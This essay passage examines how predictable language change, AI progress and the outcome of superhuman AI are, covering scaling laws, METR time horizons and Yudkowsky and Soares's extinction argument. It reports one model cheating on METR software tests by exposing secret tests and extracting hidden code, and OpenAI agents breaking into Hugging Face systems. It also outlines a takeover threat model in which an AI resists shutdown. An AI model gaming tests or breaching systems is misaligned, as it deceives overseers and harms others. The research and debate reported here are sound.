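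The test's result also depends on how researchers group the years. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the test with 13 groupings. In most of them, between three and seven verbs passed, so the overall result held. But different verbs passed each time, and only *light*, *smell*, *sneak* and *wake* passed in most groupings. In the original grouping, for example, the regular form of *burn* already had 86% of uses in the first period. Counted by decade, its share rose from 36% to 62% and then to 82%, which looks more like strong selection than drift. The test also misses selection that changes direction, because the rise and the fall cancel out.

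Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, used a method that works better when selection is strong and when shares are near 0 or 100%. The clearest cases of selection were *catch*, *light*, *quit* and *wake*, which were becoming more irregular, and *burn*, *dwell*, *lean*, *learn*, *smell* and *spill*, which were becoming more regular. Newberry and colleagues had found that drift alone could explain the changes in *burn* and *spill*. Only *light*, *wake* and *smell* stand out in all three analyses. A forecaster can be moderately confident that *lit*, *woke* and *smelled* will keep their lead if speakers' preferences last.

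Preferences do not always last. Guerrero Montero and colleagues also studied Spanish words affected by official spelling reforms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They could date each reform fairly accurately from word counts alone. A forecaster who had only the counts from before a reform would have had no warning of it.

### Groups that agree on a name

Historians of language see each change only once, but experimenters can create a small convention many times, as the Music Lab researchers did with hit songs.

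In *The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli asked volunteers to name a face in a photograph. In each round, a computer paired the volunteers, and each person typed a name without seeing their partner's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Nobody knew how large the group was or what most of its members were doing. In groups of 24 to 96 people where anyone could meet anyone, a single name took over. Where people could meet only a few fixed neighbours, different names tended to survive in different parts of the network.

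A forecaster who knows who can meet whom can predict fairly well whether the group will agree, but predicting which name will win is harder. If people copied one another at random, each name's chance of winning would equal its current share, as under drift. With 24 people and 24 different names, that is about 4% each at the start. The forecast improves once one name is ahead, as it does for a song after its first downloads.

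A slight preference changes this, especially in a large group. Suppose two names, A and B, start with half the group each, and each time somebody switches, the switch is r times as likely to be towards A as towards B. In a group of N people, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

| Advantage of A in each switch | A wins in a group of 24 | A wins in a group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 50% | 50% |
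| 1% (r = 1.01) | 53% | 73% |
| 10% (r = 1.1) | 76% | over 99.9% |

An advantage too small to notice in one pair can make the result for a large group nearly certain, but if there is no advantage, a large group is no easier to predict than a small one.

In the 2025 paper *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The groups had between 24 and 200 members, all copies of the same model. In each round, two members each picked a name from a fixed list, typically of ten letters. The experimenters told them that they would gain points for a match and lose points otherwise, but not that they belonged to a group. Each member could see its own last few rounds. The experimenters tested Anthropic's Claude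 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, none of which are recent models any longer.

With all four models, the groups came to agree on one name. Some letters won much more often than about one run in ten, the rate expected if all ten had been equally likely to win. This happened even where single models, asked to choose before any interaction, showed no preference. Their preferences appeared only in how they responded to earlier matches and failures. A forecaster could therefore have made a good guess at the winner after watching many earlier runs, but not by testing the models one at a time.

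Ashery and colleagues also added members that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name, but the number needed varied widely with the model and the names involved. In a similar experiment with people that Centola and others published in 2018, the threshold was about a quarter of the group. Participants in these experiments chose from short lists under fixed rewards, but real speakers can invent words, belong to several groups, and may want to sound different from their parents.

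### An argument that machines cannot converse

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from the unpredictability of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, is impossible for mathematical reasons. In the first edition, dated 2023, the argument runs roughly as follows:

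1. Such a machine would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, one needs a mathematical model that can predict that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

It follows that nobody can build the machine. Landgrebe and Smith consider this as certain as the impossibility of perpetual motion. They accept that AI succeeds at narrow tasks such as translation, but argue that machines will never master human language and that conversation machines are "doomed to fail".

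Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and they usually cope with vague requests and unstated assumptions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested some of them in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. The test was short, and a machine can fool a judge while lacking many human abilities. Still, a reader who took the book as a forecast about chatbots would have expected a different result.

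Landgrebe and Smith kept their thesis in the 2025 second edition of their book. They argue that a language model calculates likely continuations from patterns in existing text, and that it has no understanding, intentions or will. They may be right. But their first edition counts a machine as generally intelligent if it can cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. A machine might meet that standard without intentions, so their argument does not show that machines will fail to meet it.

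### Predicting a system and reproducing what it can do

The argument's weakest step is the third, because predicting what a system will do and reproducing what it can do are different tasks. One fair coin can do everything another can, and no statistical test could tell their results apart, but it predicts the other's next toss correctly only half the time. Anyone can reproduce rule 110 by running it, even though there may be no way to learn the result much sooner. A good weather model can produce a realistic storm for a day three months ahead without predicting the weather on that day.

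The same difference appears in how developers train language models. Let p(w) be the probability that the next word people write is w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. Training penalises the model by −log₂ q(w) when the next word turns out to be w. On average, the penalty is

−Σ p(w) log₂ q(w) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied people's choices are in that context. No model can reduce it without more information. The second term is zero when the model's probabilities match the real ones, and larger models with more training data generally bring it closer to zero.

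Suppose that after some phrase, people write "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time, and "water" and "milk" an eighth of the time each. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is the average penalty of a perfect model. A model that gives each word a probability of a quarter has an average penalty of 2 bits. Even the perfect model's best guess at the next word is wrong half the time. Yet if it chooses words at random with these probabilities, nobody could distinguish its choices from those of people. To take part in a conversation, a machine only has to say something a competent speaker might have said, and there are usually many such things.

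Landgrebe and Smith could accept this and reply that even the probabilities cannot be estimated, because conversations keep changing. The philosopher Ernie Lepore makes this point in his endorsement of the book, writing that every dialogue is different and that old patterns never work. This argument is better because it does not assume that a machine must predict anyone's exact words. A model trained on last year's text may misread this year's slang. But people also learn to talk from past conversations and then manage new ones, and language models regularly give sensible answers to sentences that nobody has written before. Old patterns evidently carry over to many new conversations, although nobody has shown that they carry over to all.

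The argument also depends on "emulate" meaning the same thing throughout. If it means copying how the brain works, language models do not emulate the brain, and their success at conversation counts against the claim that emulation is the only way. If it means matching what people can do, success does not require a model that predicts a particular brain.

A formula can also predict some changes in a language without being able to produce sentences in it. Lieberman and colleagues used one to estimate how many irregular verbs will be left in the year 2500. A language model that produces fluent present-day English has no such formula built in, and it may be no better than a linguist at guessing which of today's slang will survive.

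None of this shows that a machine can match every human ability. Much conversation leaves written records that a model can learn from, but a skill that leaves few records or depends on having a body might be harder to reproduce. Whether it is depends on the skill and the available data, and cannot be inferred from the difficulty of predicting people.

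## The pace of AI progress

Before training a language model, a company can forecast fairly well what the model's average error in predicting text will be. It is much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. People who follow the same evidence disagree by decades about when machines will match human professionals. So one field, and sometimes one model, can present both reducible and non-reducible problems.

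### Forecasting the loss

Engineers call the average penalty the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how it depends on the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each model read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then fitted this formula to the results:

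L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term exists because a model of limited size can represent only some of the patterns in language, and the third because the model learns from a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays the same.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is statistically irreducible for any model that sees only the preceding text. Nobody has measured E directly; it is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, far beyond any model in the data.

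The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This loss uses natural logarithms, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e^(−1.94), or 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a model of this size, called Chinchilla. They had predicted that it would beat Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, because it was trained with the same amount of computing on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

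### Correcting the constants

The formula itself has held up better than its first constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them again:

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible constant, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
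| Size term for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions give nearly the same estimate for Chinchilla. Their estimates differ more for a model ten times as large, and most for the lowest possible loss.

The original error arose because the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early and because the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters a great deal when the formula raises 100 billion to that power. The paper's margins of error were a warning sign, because they were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the paper probably used fewer than 500. The original constants also implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla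 was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20.

Practical advice based on the formula survived the correction. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget if α and β are about equal. For a computing budget C, that ratio is proportional to

C^((α − β)/(α + β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is −0.025, so a budget 100 times larger lowers the best ratio by only 11%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 method poorly predicts the loss of large models from that of small ones, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing grows. A developer can therefore be more confident about how to divide a budget than about the resulting loss.

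### From loss to abilities

A model's loss is only loosely linked to the abilities customers want, such as fixing a program or checking a contract. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on whether losses at small scale predict performance on particular tasks at larger scale. A simple linear relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

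On some tasks, models show no ability until they reach a certain size. On others, larger models do worse, or get worse and then better. Part of this comes from scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A forecaster who looked only at whole tasks would see an ability appear suddenly, though the underlying skill had improved gradually. Small errors in her estimate for each step would also grow over the whole task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and she expects 97% success per step when the truth is 98%, she predicts 54% for the whole task instead of 67%. She could avoid this by forecasting single steps, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better choice of measure removes only some of the irregularity.

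The same overview describes a more encouraging result from 2025. Models trained on the same text to the same loss have about equal abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore predict a new model's abilities from those of existing models with the same loss, but can't predict its abilities at a loss that no model has reached.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, measured before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress between them came from the later training, which this loss doesn't measure. After GPT-5.2, the loss began falling again. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,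 wrote that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once their loss reached about 0.76. This figure can't be compared with Chinchilla's because the text and tokens differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Measuring ability in human hours

Researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried a different simplification. They replaced the long list of things a model can and can't do with one number, the length of the tasks it can complete.

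To get this number, METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. A task that takes a person exactly h gives the model an even chance. If b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of two hours does not mean that a model works for two hours, since it may finish in minutes.

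When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every 207 days in their main estimate. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time now depended strongly on which models one included. The last column shows what each doubling time implies if one starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes:

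| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The data don't determine which of these rows a forecaster should use. The last row reflects recent progress best, but it is based on the fewest models and could show a temporary burst. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

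Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, accounts for METR having timed people on only some of the tasks and ignored their failed attempts. The horizons of single models could move by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make the error grow with task length and distort the trend.

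A different objection is that equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models, without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes, and models passed 30 minutes about two years later. If Fithian is right, horizons grew rapidly in those years partly because difficulty hardly rises over that range.

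### Eleven hours or 270

By 2026, models were also nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit, and this model failed too few. All three doubling times in the table predict a horizon within that interval for the month the model was released, so the result could not show which was right.

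Cheating made it hard to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model the organisation had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons, treating the cheating differently each time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, they ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours.

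Counting a cheat as a failure gives the lowest value, although the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The highest value comes from counting it as a success, so it partly measures skill at breaking tests. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so how a few cases of cheating are counted could change the result a lot. METR considered none of the values reliable. At a doubling time of 89 days, the gap between the lowest and the highest is more than a year of progress.

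METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential for some abilities. Models were weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

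### Horizons at work

Benchmarks consist of tasks that can be written down and scored. Ordinary work often can't be, but two AI companies have now published figures on it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) succeeded at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

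In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam requires 80% reliability instead and puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks, and at 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap was expected, because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

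The same company's agents complete half of tasks that are about two hours long, but they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Anyone who forecasts when AI will "do a day's work" therefore has to state how often it must succeed.

Naam concedes that exponential growth would soon close such a gap, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. The period is short, and researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the slower growth, unlike the benchmark, is evidence about the target that people care about.

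### Two sets of dates

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It updated its forecasts in November 2026. The project sees at least an even chance of an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research and development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He notes that the dates would be later if companies or governments slowed development.

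In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median would be later.

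The two forecasts are about different events. An AI system could take over AI research at one company years before any system outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and diplomats. But this difference cannot explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because the AI Futures forecasters expect the second event to follow soon after the first. The main disagreement is over whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in other fields.

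The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked them to assume that science continued without major disruption. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. A year earlier, the date for every task was 2060. Neither 2047 nor 2116 can be a precise measure of what the researchers know.

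### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of large milestones were usually too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

By contrast, more recent forecasts of test scores have tended to be too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from competitive forecasters. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected a best score of 57% in June 2022 and 63% in June 2023. The language model Chinchilla had already scored 67.5% by March 2022. On a set of competition mathematics problems they expected 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well computers would recognise images altered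 to mislead them.

A year later the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can't be judged yet, and its accuracy so far depends on which quantity is measured. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz considers the speed-up of research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because tools that handle only short tasks can still make a company much faster.

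### Tetlock on accuracy and horizon

The most systematic evidence about human forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the mid-1980s he collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and at about five years it was close to chance.

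Tetlock then led a team in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions resolved within about a year. The best 2% of the forecasters, the first superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. Skill therefore lets people forecast further ahead, as better measurement does for the weather. But these results cover months, not decades, so a superforecaster who predicts AGI in 2047 has a proven record on a different kind of problem.

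Forecast accuracy falls faster with horizon for some targets than for others. Tetlock and others scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Expertise can help with long-range forecasts when a process is slow and its ingredients are known. Whether AI progress is such a process depends partly on how much it still needs new ideas.

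### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that new ideas set a limit on prediction in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

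The second step is the most important. If someone could work out today what will be discovered in 2040, the discovery would be made today. Popper also claimed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because it could get them only by doing the work, as with an irreducible cellular automaton. He argued that this also applies to an outsider predicting what a scientist will find, because the outsider belongs to the same society and the argument covers a whole society of predictors.

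Critics have challenged the argument on several grounds, and in 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach questioned whether any of Popper's arguments against historical prediction was valid. One difficulty is that people can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made without predicting its content. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project could not have written down the sequence, but they expected to finish in 15 years, and the project took 13. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise predicted that Chinchilla would do better than Gopher without knowing what it would learn. Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

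The argument against dating AI milestones applies best where progress depends on an idea nobody has had yet, so it does not rule out every forecast. Since the 1950s, for example, physicists have expected practical fusion power within a few decades, and nobody could list the remaining problems in advance. If AI can reach a milestone with more computing, more data and known methods, a forecaster can extrapolate those inputs. If the milestone needs an unknown method, she can use only the base rate of such discoveries, which gives a wide range of dates. AI researchers disagree about which case describes their field, which explains much of their disagreement about dates.

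### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolation has a further problem if AI does part of the research. Better models would then help produce their successors sooner, creating an amplifying feedback loop.

Suppose a measure of ability doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more:

| Number of doublings | Each takes 10% less | All take the same | Each takes 10% more |
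|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

The times in the first column form a shrinking geometric series, like the one behind Lorenz's limit on weather forecasts, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total. In reality some shortage, perhaps of chips or electricity, would interrupt the series first. The columns differ by eight months after five doublings and by sixteen years after twenty. But after the first doubling, the only evidence of which column is right is whether the second takes 3.6 months or 4.4, and nobody can measure ability precisely enough to tell.

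The best evidence for such feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the company's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026 and found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months.

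Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Naam offers other explanations for the public part of the record. Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because spending covers more than training compute.

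A public contest gives more direct evidence against strong feedback, though on a small scale. Participants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already strong entry. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain, so the models were competitive only on small budgets. The models tested were also older than the ones Anthropic was using by October.

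Even very capable agents speed up research only as much as the remaining human work allows. If agents do a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do half the work of research ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and even infinitely fast agents would only double its speed. If agents do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the factor is 5.3. A forecaster therefore needs to know which parts of research agents will take over next. Progress has been uneven so far, with OpenAI reporting success rates of 79% for one kind of work and 25% for another.

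Several people who had thought carefully about this question were surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, they underestimated feedback over about a year, a horizon at which the table suggests forecasts should still be fairly good.

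### Warnings that change the schedule

Developers can also slow down, and in 2026 some did, partly because of warnings about their own models. In August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of ability in computer attacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks.

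Forecasts of AI progress are partly reflexive, like the epidemic projections of 2020. A forecast of very rapid progress may lead companies or governments to delay it, or competitors to hurry.

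## Whether the outcome of superhuman AI can be predicted

People who disagree by decades about when AI will surpass human beings could still agree about what would happen next. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make a forecast about superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than people at almost every mental task. They claim that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human being will die, but they do not claim to know when or how.

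The forecast is conditional, like the projection of 510,000 deaths from an uncontrolled epidemic. If governments stopped the research and everyone lived, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, the forecast would not be wrong.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into hard calls, such as the date of an invention, and easy calls, which someone can make with near certainty despite knowing few details. Quirk quotes their two main examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book.

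The first example is a lottery ticket that somebody will buy tomorrow. A forecaster does not know how the buyer will pick her numbers or which numbers will come up. But if the lottery draws six numbers from 49, only one of the 13,983,816 possible combinations wins the jackpot, so she will almost certainly not win it, whatever she picks.

The second is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. The cube will melt, although nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes. Melting a gram of ice takes about 80 calories, and a gram of water releases about one calorie for each degree it cools. A 20-gram cube therefore needs about 1,600 calories, and 200 grams of water at 80 °C can release about 16,000 before reaching freezing point. The forecaster needs only a coarse-grained description of the glass, consisting of two masses and a temperature.

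The forecast that a lottery ticket will lose is safe because the machine makes every combination equally likely, and the forecast that ice will melt is safe because the physics of heat makes nearly every path of the molecules end in liquid water. Uncertainty alone would not make either forecast safe. If the ticket buyer's brother had rigged the machine, there would still be 13,983,816 combinations, but the forecast that the ticket will lose would be much less secure.

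Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and lists the predictions he found. Someone in 1975 could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and someone in 2006 could have predicted that a superintelligence would be able to predict how carefully chosen proteins fold. One of the calls failed when the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about 10 km after her aeroplane broke up over Czechoslovakia in 1972. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

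These examples illustrate the idea, but they cannot show how often forecasts that look easy come true, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them knowing the results. Measuring that would require a full list of forecasts that people considered easy at the time, which might well include Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985.

### The steps that carry the confidence

The argument for extinction runs roughly as follows:

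1. If research continues, somebody will build a superintelligence, since no known law of physics makes the human brain the upper limit.
2. Nobody will understand how it works inside. Developers do not write the rules by which a modern AI thinks. They calculate, for each of hundreds of billions of numbers, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the correct output more probable. They then adjust all the numbers and repeat this until the AI performs well.
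3. It will have goals that its developers did not intend, because training selects for behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
4. People will not survive its pursuit of those goals. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, and people might switch the AI off or build a rival to it.
5. People will be unable to stop it.
6. Developers will not get a second attempt. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

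For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for energy-rich food in a world without ice cream. Aliens watching them could hardly have predicted that we would prefer ice cream to everything they ate. They argue that developers will likewise find it hard to predict what an AI will prefer once it has options that did not exist during training. Quirk mostly accepts this, but doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that an AI would be creative enough to invent those options itself.

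The fifth step rests partly on a historical comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that people did not think possible, much as the Spanish used guns that were unknown to the Aztecs. The comparison is not clear-cut, because smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish. A defender of the book could reply that a superintelligence might also use disease and recruit human allies.

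For the sixth step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence with three kinds of engineering problem. Engineers cannot retrieve a space probe for repair, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a computer's defences have to withstand intelligent attackers. They argue that a superintelligence would combine all these difficulties, and that engineers would face them without understanding the machine.

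Since the forecast assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, its probability depends on the other five steps. Someone who thinks each step has a 90% chance of being true, if the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion a 59% chance (0.9⁵). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she needs to be about 99% sure of each step.

Yudkowsky has warned against forecasting an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who do this tend to forget that if the early steps happen, the later ones become more likely. They also overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. Suppose a superintelligence could defeat humanity in ten independent ways, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even though each is unlikely to work on its own.

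But the ways may not be independent. If all ten require the AI to build factories without anyone noticing, and there is a 60% chance that it can, the total probability cannot exceed 60%. As with the coin tosses, the forecaster has to know how the parts depend on one another.

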